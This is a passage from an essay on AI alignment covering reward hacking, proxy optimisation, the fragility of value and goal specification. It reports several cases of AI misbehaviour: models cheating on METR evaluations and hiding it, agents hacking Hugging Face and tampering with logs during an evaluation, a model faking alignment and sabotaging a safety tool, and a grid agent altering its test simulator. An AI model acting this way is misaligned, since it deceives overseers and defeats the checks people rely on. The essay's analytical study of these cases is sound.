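The model did the same things in all three rows, but the rows differ in what counts as completing a task. The model can do very long tasks if it only has to produce a result that the scoring program accepts, but its horizon is at least twenty times shorter if it has to solve the problem within the rules. METR normally counts cheating as failure. The middle estimate is so uncertain because throwing out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. OpenAI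 had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Neither evaluation shows which of the two faults produced the cheating. METR's tests are not the rewards OpenAI used in training. The model may have cheated because cheating had earned rewards before, or because training that rewarded only honest solutions still taught it to aim for whatever a scorer accepts. OpenAI could check its records, but an outside evaluator, like the customer with the sorting program, sees only the result.

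METR also believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some apparent cheating might therefore come from uncertainty about the rules. If a task asks a model to make a program run faster but doesn't say to leave the timer alone, a model that tampers with the timer has broken a rule that nobody stated. That explanation is weaker for the two GPT-5.6 Sol examples, because designers who hide the tests and the answer usually don't want the model to find them.

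A more serious incident gives some evidence about what such systems are trying to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' reasoning during six days at OpenAI. The agents seemed to want to understand how the scorer worked more than to steal answers, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the same motive in its summary of the report. According to Greenblatt (2026), in the same report, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

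This finding makes some candidate goals less likely. A system that wanted only to have the right answers would have little use for the scorer once it had them, while one that wanted the scorer to count its attempts as successes would have good reason to study it. Interest in the scorer alone wouldn't show an intent to cheat, since an honest system might also want to know how the scoring works, but an honest system would have no reason to tamper with logs. The investigators' account of the motive doesn't establish whether the agents valued passing the evaluation for its own sake or as a means to something else.

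### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment on what a model learns when its training rewards cheating. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive.

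When the researchers asked the model to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. They then tried to correct the model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. This only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so an inspector who only talked to it would have missed the problem.

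The researchers also varied the instructions the model received during training. Some strictly warned against reward hacking, and others explicitly allowed it. The strict warnings led to much more misalignment than the permission did. Anthropic says it now gives this permission, which it calls inoculation prompting, when training its Claude models, as a precaution against cheating it fails to detect.

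The result seems backwards, but it makes sense if rewarding a model for cheating after a strict warning also strengthens its tendency to defy instructions. A model that has permission to cheat is doing what its instructions allow. The Decoder reports a similar theory, that a model which treats cheating as allowed no longer generalises from it to deception and sabotage. The experiments with insecure code fit the same explanation, since models trained on examples presented as educational did not become broadly malicious.

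Both versions rewarded cheating, but a short description changed what the model learned from it. This is good evidence for premise 2, that the same rewards fit several goals. It also means that designers who forbid cheating but keep rewarding it could be teaching something worse than cheating. Permitting cheating doesn't stop it, however. A company that allowed its programming system to copy test answers might keep the system from learning sabotage and still ship the useless sorting program.

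It is less clear that the model acquired harmful goals. Anthropic published a sample of the model's private reasoning, in which the model described its real objective as hacking Anthropic's servers and then made up a harmless-sounding goal to tell the user. A model that has learned to play a villain might write the same passage. The weakened detection tool is stronger evidence because it was work that could have had consequences. Since the researchers had given the model hints about how to cheat, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

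### Three ways to read an instruction

Designers can also give a system a goal by telling it what to do, but an instruction, like a reward, can fit several goals. Suppose Priya is going to a wedding in Rome on Saturday afternoon and tells her AI assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday." The cheapest flight leaves late on Friday and stops for most of a day in Oslo, so she would miss the ceremony. Meanwhile, the couple have moved the wedding to Naples and written to their guests, but Priya hasn't seen the message.

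| How the assistant reads the instruction | What would fulfil it |
| --- | --- |
| By its literal meaning | The cheapest flight to Rome that leaves on Friday, through Oslo |
| By what Priya meant | The cheapest Friday flight that gets her to Rome in time for the wedding |
| By what she would want on reflection | A flight to Naples |

Each of these bookings fulfils only one reading. In most weeks, though, the cheapest flight is reasonable and nobody has moved the wedding, so a single booking fulfils all three. An assistant that has always handled ordinary bookings correctly could therefore be following any of the three readings.

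The first two readings correspond to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by uttering it. Roughly, a speaker who means something intends the hearer to believe or do it, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. Hearers recognise it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and has mentioned what they need to know. Priya didn't mention arriving in time because she assumed that anyone who knew about the wedding would work it out.

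Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI systems should not follow instructions extremely literally. He thinks following the speaker's intention is a better aim but a demanding one, because it may require a complete model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meanings. Following intentions can also lead to bad results, since people sometimes intend things that are misinformed or harmful.

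Intentions can also be incomplete. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are usually partial and which people fill in as they go along. Priya may never have considered whether saving £15 is worth an extra two hours at the airport. If so, there may be no fact about which flight she meant, just as Dennett's diner didn't want an exact number of beans. Even perfect knowledge of her intentions would not then settle which flight to book.

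The third reading corresponds to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they were rational and informed. It avoids the wasted trip to Rome. But nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the assistant has to infer them by correcting the ones it does observe. It might get this wrong, for example if Priya had been looking forward to Rome anyway. Informed preferences can also be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume, who held that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming other people. In this case the assistant can tell Priya about the message and ask what she wants to do.

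A failed instruction, like a failed reward, can be explained in more than one way. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Perhaps he meant something more limited and whoever granted the wish took his words too literally, in which case a better interpretation would have helped him. Or perhaps he meant exactly what he said but hadn't thought about food, in which case the granter understood him and needed to consider what he would want on reflection.

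### Alignment through language

A reward is a single number, which can signal to the paperclip machine that something went well but not that paperclips matter and pictures of them don't. Designers can explain that difference in a sentence. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment.

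He starts from a problem that economists study, in which one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. For example, a customer who orders groceries online wants them fresh, while the grocer wants to get rid of stock that is about to expire. The grocer can get away with it because the customer doesn't see the shelves. The argument then goes like this:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
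2. Value-alignment problems have the same structure, so they are mainly problems of unequal information too.
3. Solving such a problem requires some way of transferring information, and the more complex the information, the more powerful the means of transferring it has to be.
4. Language can transfer complex information in a way that nothing else can.
5. Sufficiently complex alignment problems therefore require language.

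LaCroix uses "language" to mean the general capacity behind human languages. Its main distinguishing feature is that speakers combine simple expressions into complex ones, whose meaning depends on the parts and how they fit together. A limited vocabulary and a finite set of rules therefore allow an unlimited number of messages. LaCroix contrasts this with simpler signalling systems, such as those of bees and bacteria. Reward seems closer to these simpler systems. A designer who discovers a new way of faking paperclips can describe it in a sentence, but the machine would have to try that trick or a similar one to learn about it from reward alone.

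The first premise relies on a result about contracts. A principal who knew everything the agent knew could offer a contract that made the agent act exactly as the principal wished, even if the two wanted different things. This works with a grocer, who wants to be paid. But a machine that wanted only images of paperclips might not want anything a contract could offer, so its designers could have nothing to bargain with even if they knew all about it. They could retrain it or switch it off, but only while they remained in control. So complete information doesn't solve the problem unless the principal can also reward or control the agent.

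Even so, the conclusion that alignment requires language is plausible for complicated goals. It is also modest, because it doesn't claim that language is enough. LaCroix takes it to set a lower limit on how hard alignment is. Cappelen and Dever's concern about alien concepts suggests one reason language might not be enough. If a system means something else by "harm", a designer's sentence about harm gives it the wrong information.

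### Understanding an intention and being moved by it

Someone might reply that existing language models already understand people very well. A current model that is told about the wedding and asked for the cheapest flight will probably point out that the one through Oslo arrives too late. It could also explain that a company wants real paperclips and that a photograph would not do. The idea of a machine that ruins everything by taking its orders literally then seems outdated, because it comes from a time when programs did follow instructions literally.

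This is largely right as a point about understanding, and it matters because a system must be able to represent the intended goal before it can pursue it.

A system can understand an intention without being motivated to carry it out. A con artist has to know what victims want, often better than an honest salesman does, but uses that knowledge to exploit them. Similarly, a system could correctly represent what its designers intend and use this only to predict what they will reward. It would then have correct beliefs about the intention, but fulfilling it would not be among its final values. Asking the system what its designers meant wouldn't reveal whether it had this value, since it would answer correctly either way.

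METR found in 2025 that models knew users didn't intend the cheating and cheated anyway, which is hard to explain if all they lacked was understanding. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol both cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI itself reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. This concealment also suggests that the problem isn't just a lack of understanding, because a system needs some grasp of what overseers would object to in order to hide it from them.

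The reasons models state are often not the ones that produced their answers, so a model's written reasoning may be poor evidence of what it knew. METR has some evidence that this problem is smaller for complicated behaviour. It gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the writing almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. Written reasoning would probably also reveal a cheat that takes several steps to plan. A model might still write that users wouldn't like something without the thought affecting what it did, but the reply describes exactly that kind of idle thought.

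A better defence of the models is that they may have understood what the users intended but misjudged whether it applied. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that suspects a test might conclude that nobody needs the program and that finding the loophole is part of the exercise. People do the same when they exploit a bug in a game that they would report in a bank's software. An evaluator could check this by telling the model before it starts that the exploit doesn't count, and asking whether using it would be acceptable. If the model said no and then used it, misunderstanding would no longer be a good excuse.

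METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats. After further training, the model in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in conversation but not when programming. This suggests that people's intentions influence these models in some situations and not in others, and that stating an intention clearly helps but does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

The evidence therefore favours the reply. It shows that understanding is not enough, but it doesn't show that the models have a settled goal of getting high scores. A person can take a shortcut under pressure, knowing it is against the rules, and still sincerely prefer to be honest. The agents in the Hugging Face incident come closest to showing a settled goal, since they kept working on the scorer for days.

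The evidence also weakens LaCroix's case for treating alignment mainly as a problem of information. The models that cheated already had information about what users wanted, and more of it might not have helped. The evaluators still had less information than the models about what the models were doing, and had to recover it by reading the models' reasoning. Language helped with that because the models reasoned in words.

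Better understanding could even make the problem harder to detect, because a system that can predict what its designers want can also predict which cheats they would notice. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly open and that OpenAI caught and reported so much misbehaviour, because this suggests that more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR might worry more about a later model that cheated much less, since that model could have learned either to respect people's intentions or to evade the monitors. METR thinks that an outside evaluation before release can't determine which of these happened, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

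## How close to the intended goal is close enough

According to premise 4, some candidate goals lead to outcomes that the designers would firmly reject. The designers could accept some imprecision if every goal that passed their tests were nearly as good as the intended one. A machine that made its paperclips a millimetre too long would only annoy its owners, but one that taped up a photograph would give them no paperclips. Both machines come close to the intended goal in some sense, so we need to know which kind of closeness matters.

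### The fragility of value

In a 2009 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human value is fragile because losing even one of certain components would make the future worthless, though he doesn't think this is true of every component. He imagines a mind with all our values except that it doesn't care whether anyone has experiences. It might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. A mind that lacked only our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent moment forever.

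His example of molecular smiley faces illustrates a different mistake, which is valuing a sign of happiness instead of happiness itself. A system learns to value smiles because happy people smile, and later fills space with molecule-sized smiley faces. The paperclip machine may similarly value images of paperclips instead of paperclips.

These stories all involve systems powerful enough to rearrange the world. We can't learn from them how bad a smaller error would be, or what a weaker system with the same error would do.

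### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of an AI's goal becomes disastrous. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot receives a goal that includes only some of these attributes and pursues it as far as it can.

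If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still give up a little of that attribute in exchange for something its goal mentions. This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest level might be quite acceptable. The main theorem adds two conditions that make it one:

- If we push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each further gain is eventually worth less than what it displaces.
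- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, complete optimisation will eventually push the true value below any given level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the goal includes and however the robot optimises it.

To illustrate the conditions, suppose we have ten units of a resource to divide between two goods, a and b. Each good starts with one unit, which leaves eight to allocate. The true value is √a + √b, but the system values only a. The last column gives the true value with natural logarithms in place of the square roots.

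| Stage | a | b | √a + √b | log a + log b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a has absorbed the spare units | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2.20 |
| a has taken most of b's unit | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| a has taken nearly all of it | 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| a has everything | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | No lower limit |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |

The omission does no harm while spare units last, and the true value doubles. Designers who watched only this stage would have good reason to be pleased. The true value starts to fall when resources shift from b to a.

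With square roots, the damage is limited because b can never contribute less than zero. The final value of 3.16 is well below the best possible but still better than the start. With logarithms, b's contribution has no floor, so the second condition holds and the outcome gets worse without limit. If the true value were simply a + b, moving the last unit would not lower it.

Under the square roots, the loss also depends on scarcity. The last step removes about 21% of the true value when there are ten units to share, but about 3% when there are 1,000. Under logarithms, the last step is disastrous however many units there are. Air is more like the logarithm, because people without it die whatever else they have. Music is probably more like the square root.

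The harm also depends on how hard the system optimises. A system with the same faulty goal would have done only good if it had stopped at nine units.

### Goals that leave nothing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that completely ignore some attributes. The philosopher Neth objected that a goal can also take account of everything we care about, but in a simplified way, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Cross and colleagues show that goals sensitive to every attribute can be catastrophic too.

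They test another measure of closeness, the proportion of possible states to which the system and its designers give the same value. In their example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| State | Value to people | Value to the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
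| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four states and will still cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a goal can be catastrophic even if it differs from theirs about only one state. Twenty switches with two settings each have over a million configurations, so a system could agree with its designers about more than 99.9999% of them and still aim for a crash.

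An AI's goal can contain more error without being catastrophic if people regard many states as perfect. In this model no state can score above 1, so a catastrophic goal has to undervalue all the perfect states as well as overvalue a terrible one.

Like the theorems about feedback, this proof shows that a bad goal can pass, not that training is likely to produce one. The error in the example is also as large as possible, since the worst state gets the highest score. An engineer who tested only one configuration of the junction would surely test the one that makes the trains collide, but with a million configurations, the engineer might not know which ones to worry about.

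Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through the amount of information a goal contains about what people want. They consider goals that score outcomes rather than actions. Their standard of comparison is a system that acts with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A very capable robot with an unrelated goal might do far more damage. They prove a lower limit on the information that a safe goal needs:

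bits ≥ D / p

D is larger when an unrelated goal would lead to results further below the level that counts as safe. The attainability p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The formula includes p because designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has only a small chance of being attainable, the goal has to identify many of them so that the system can fall back on another if one turns out to be impossible.

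Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula can give a much smaller figure. If the safe level is 0.5, an unrelated goal scores 0.01 after allowing for variation, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical photograph takes up. This is only a minimum, and a safe goal might need much more, but the formula alone doesn't show that the amount is impractical.

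The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. In reality, someone who knows that a blackout in Paris would be bad can guess that one in Rome would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assume that knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's. They expect that more realistic kinds of generalisation won't solve the problem, but leave that question for future work.

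Their most practical example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass regular simulation tests. Since most outages occur when a safety mechanism shuts something down, the agent makes the mechanism less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could forbid either trick, but only after thinking of it or seeing the damage. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless.

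### Over-optimising an imperfect measure

A proxy is a measure or goal used in place of the one people really care about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the danger of relying on a proxy with a story, probably invented, about a nail factory. When the factory had a quota for the number of nails, it made vast quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made huge, useless ones. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

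Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Companies often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a chat model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large fixed reward model so they could calculate the "true" reward of any answer, which they called the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that optimising a proxy at first raised the gold reward in proportion to the square root of the chat model's distance from its original behaviour. Beyond a certain distance, the gold reward fell.

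Aouad and colleagues tested how much the peak improves when the proxy has more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxies to choose the best of a varying number of them, since choosing from more answers means optimising harder.

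The best achievable gain grew extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The pattern held for larger proxies and when a third of the comparisons were wrong, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The theory behind the pattern suggests that the distance designers let a system move from its original behaviour should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

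The effect also appears without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train a chat model directly on people's preferences.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same pattern to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

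In one traffic simulation, the true aim was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a system that controlled a few of the cars learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the flaw in the proxy did not show up in ordinary traffic.

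The table gives the median true reward in four of their tasks. Higher numbers are better. "Restrained" means the system was also penalized for departing from the reference policy, using the best kind and amount of penalty tested.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, restrained | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
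| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The same proxies that did great harm when the system pursued them alone did some good when it stayed close to familiar behaviour. In the traffic and insulin dosing tasks, this restraint led to most of the improvement that the true reward would have produced. The improvement was much smaller in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by some decisions.

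Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee, provided that the system never does anything the reference policy wouldn't sometimes do:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gains are measured in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, r is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the system has moved from the situations the reference policy leads to. If r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.8, the true gain is at least (1.8 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the system moves further, so that χ² is 25 and the proxy gain is 2.4, the lower limit falls to (2.4 − 3.0) / 0.8 = −0.75, and the true gain is no longer guaranteed to be positive even though the proxy gain is larger.

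Small differences in a system's actions can add up to a large difference in outcomes. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin than usual at each step saved money but eventually pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. This is why limiting the situations the system got into worked better there than limiting each action.

In these experiments, researchers can locate the peak because they can compute the true reward. Ordinary developers can't, and see only the proxy score, which keeps rising. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose systems should limit optimisation as a matter of principle. The "true" reward in the chat experiments is itself only a better reward model than the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chat model could hack it too with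 enough optimisation.

A system can still be useful when its optimisation is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal that contains very little information about what people want can lead to better results than acting blindly, if it is the right goal and the system optimises it to the right degree. They call this Goldilocks' Law. But a system confined to familiar behaviour may never find a cure for cancer that nobody has thought of.

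### The case for tolerating near misses

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that people would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than another person with the same influence.

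One reply is that similar values can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them to the limit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and would agree about most practical matters. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer to leave it empty.

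This example is disturbing, but it doesn't refute Grace's argument that anyone with this worry should worry about more than AI. If the worry is justified, giving almost anyone unlimited power would be dangerous too. Differences between people's values may do little harm now partly because nobody can pursue their values to such an extreme.

Grace also thinks training could bring a system's values very close to ours. Someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But networks that learn from photographs almost never generate faces without noses. She asks for an example of values close enough to ours that training would produce them, yet different enough to lead to disaster, and says she doesn't know of one.

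The comparison with faces is a good argument against forgotten components, but generating a typical face is a much easier test than optimisation. Grace recalls seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. Such an error hardly matters when someone looks at a few faces at random, but it matters a great deal when a system searches billions of images for the one with the highest score, if the network scores green goo very highly. The experiments of Aouad and colleagues involve the same contrast, since a flawed proxy does little harm when it is used to choose between two answers and can do much more when it is used to choose among thousands.

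Grace's best argument is therefore that systems need not search like this. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value, so it has a reason to seize any resource that would help. No physical system can maximise perfectly, and many useful ones might not come close. For example, a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make the world tidier. Customers will also have a reason to buy something else if maximisers tend to have terrible side effects.

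*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that how close is close enough depends on how superintelligent systems develop. Systems that rapidly modify themselves are likely to become maximisers, while those that develop gradually in a large economy may face more pressure to be reliable. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, are less optimistic and argue that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

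A system can do harm long before it becomes an ideal maximiser. The traffic system was not superintelligent, but it still made journeys far worse than human drivers did. However, people would notice that a motorway's slip roads were blocked and could switch the system off. The evidence from real and simulated systems supports premise 4 if "outcomes the designers would firmly reject" includes failures of this kind. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a near miss would ruin the future, because that claim depends on a degree of optimisation that nobody has observed.

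Human evolution offers some support to both sides. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people find sex, food and caring for children rewarding. Petersen notes that enough people still reproduce, although they have also found ways to enjoy sex without having children. So these rewards have been close enough to reproduction for a very long time, but he warns that what people find rewarding could eventually defeat it altogether.

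### Which errors are tolerable

Getting the relative importance of things slightly wrong is usually tolerable. In the example with two goods, suppose the system weights a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, so that it maximises 0.6√a + 0.4√b. It will give 6.92 units to a and 3.08 to b. The true value is then 4.39, only 2% below the best possible. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, b still gets about an eighth of a unit. A small weight can protect a good from disappearing, since the less of it there is, the more the system gains from adding some.

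This protection depends on the system's values having the right mathematical form as well as the right components. If the system maximised 0.6a + 0.4b instead, it would give everything to a, because a unit of a would always be worth more to it than a unit of b. The designers would have included both goods and still ended up with no b, which under the logarithmic function is as disastrous as forgetting b.

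Leaving something out of an AI system's values is tolerable if the amount of it can't fall very far, if there are enough resources for everything, or if the system stops early. The omission is much more dangerous when the thing left out is essential and the system can use it up to get more of what it values. An error that gives a terrible state a high score is tolerable only if the system can't reach that state or won't look for it. Such an error may affect only a tiny fraction of all states, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how much it matters.

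An error is harder to tolerate when the system values a sign of the intended thing instead of the thing itself, because the sign can be present without the thing. A machine that overvalues silver paperclips will still make paperclips, but one that values images of paperclips may make none once it learns to produce those images with tape. So the proximal contents that fit a system's training well are also among the most worrying candidates for what it values.

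Designers can tolerate more errors if they can correct them in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot with an incomplete goal can keep making things better if people regularly replace its goal with one that includes what currently matters most. The robot must work slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must not waste resources. In the example, people would let a grow to nine units and then tell the system to value b. Moving one unit from a to b would raise the true value from 4 to 4.24, and further moves would bring it closer to its maximum. But a system that valued only a would have a reason to prevent the change of goal, because the change would lead to less of a.

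## Ways to make a system's goal more definite

Correcting a goal later works only if the system lets people do it. Designers can also try to give the system a more definite goal from the start, so that its content is open to fewer interpretations. They could give it more senses, reward it in several ways at once, make it uncertain about its own goal, or write down what they want in ordinary language.

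### More senses and more flexible behaviour

Dennett thinks that the content of a system's states becomes more definite as the system's connections to the world become richer. In his example, a simple thermostat has a state that turns on the boiler, and we take that state to be about the room being too cold. The state is about heat only because of the thermostat's present wiring. If an engineer connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

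Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do (it would be no use for controlling a train, for example), and so fewer ways to interpret its states, until a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". If someone installed it in a water tank, it would register that the people had gone, while the simple thermostat would work as before.

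Petersen makes similar additions to the frog. Suppose it snaps only when its eye and an infrared sensor respond together. It no longer snaps at a cold metal ball, so "small dark moving thing" doesn't fully explain its behaviour, and we need at least "small dark warm moving thing". He then adds acute smell and hearing, telescopic high-speed eyes, and a memory for what to snap at, which the frog updates as it learns. A warm metal ball would now smell wrong. If the frog left wasps alone after one sting, we would also have reason to reject "insect".

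Flexible behaviour also narrows down what a system's goal could be. Bennett argues that when an animal looks for food in many different ways, the common factor is that it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A frog with only one reflex has no such variety of behaviour for a goal to explain.

Support for this proposal comes mostly from examples like these. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities predicts larger language models' choices better than smaller models'. This is consistent with the proposal, though the models' preferences may not be about outcomes.

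The extra senses limit which contents we can reasonably attribute to the frog, but Petersen allows that they may not limit the content itself. Whether they do depends partly on the theory of content. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) explores the possibility that she and Dennett disagree because he thinks that treating something as a rational agent is more basic than asking what its design is for. If that view is right, a sensor that changes the best interpretation of the frog also changes what the frog's state is about. On a theory based on selection, adding the sensor does not change the content until some process has favoured frogs for having it.

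Extra sensors help only when something that fools one doesn't fool the others. A second camera next to the first adds nothing, because the same photograph would fool both. Scales under the paperclip bin are much better, because the photograph wouldn't fool them. But a machine that understood its own design could feed its processor false data in place of the readings from the camera, the scales and any other sensor.

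A more definite goal can also be the wrong one. Suppose a farmer who wants fewer flies releases frogs like the one in Petersen's example, which moves to wherever there are more flies. These frogs definitely want more flies, so they will leave the farm once they have eaten most of the flies there.

### Several rewards at once

Petersen hopes to get a similar effect for goals by using several reward signals. Besides images of paperclips, designers could reward the machine for the feel of wire entering it and the sound of paperclips landing on the pile. Taping up a photograph would then produce only one of the three signals. He calls such systems "miktotelic", from Greek words for a blended goal.

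Blending is the difficult part. Petersen illustrates this with a story about Howard Raiffa, an expert in decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel told him to apply his own theories, Raiffa supposedly replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact, he and his wife did score the two jobs on ten objectives and weigh the scores. They then treated the result as settled for a week, without making it formal, to see how they slept.

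Petersen imagines that the couple had only three objectives. The last three columns show the totals of his scores, first unweighted and then with two sets of weights for research, comfort and culture.

| Job | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

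With weights of 5, 3 and 2, for example, Harvard gets 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67. Columbia wins on the unweighted total, but Harvard is better on two of the three objectives. Which job is better therefore depends on how the scores are combined. Petersen doesn't think people choose the combination arbitrarily. We worry about such decisions because we think one option really would be better for us and we don't know which. He takes this as a sign that the simple values add up to a further value, something like happiness, that we have never fully specified.

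A weighted total isn't enough on its own. If enough culture can always make up for a lack of comfort, the couple in effect have a single objective, which they can satisfy with either one. A blended goal for the paperclip machine would fail for the same reason. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a rule that adds up the three signals with one that takes the lowest.

| What the machine does | Image | Wire | Sound | Total | Lowest |
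| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bends wire | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Tapes up a photograph | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fakes all three signals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

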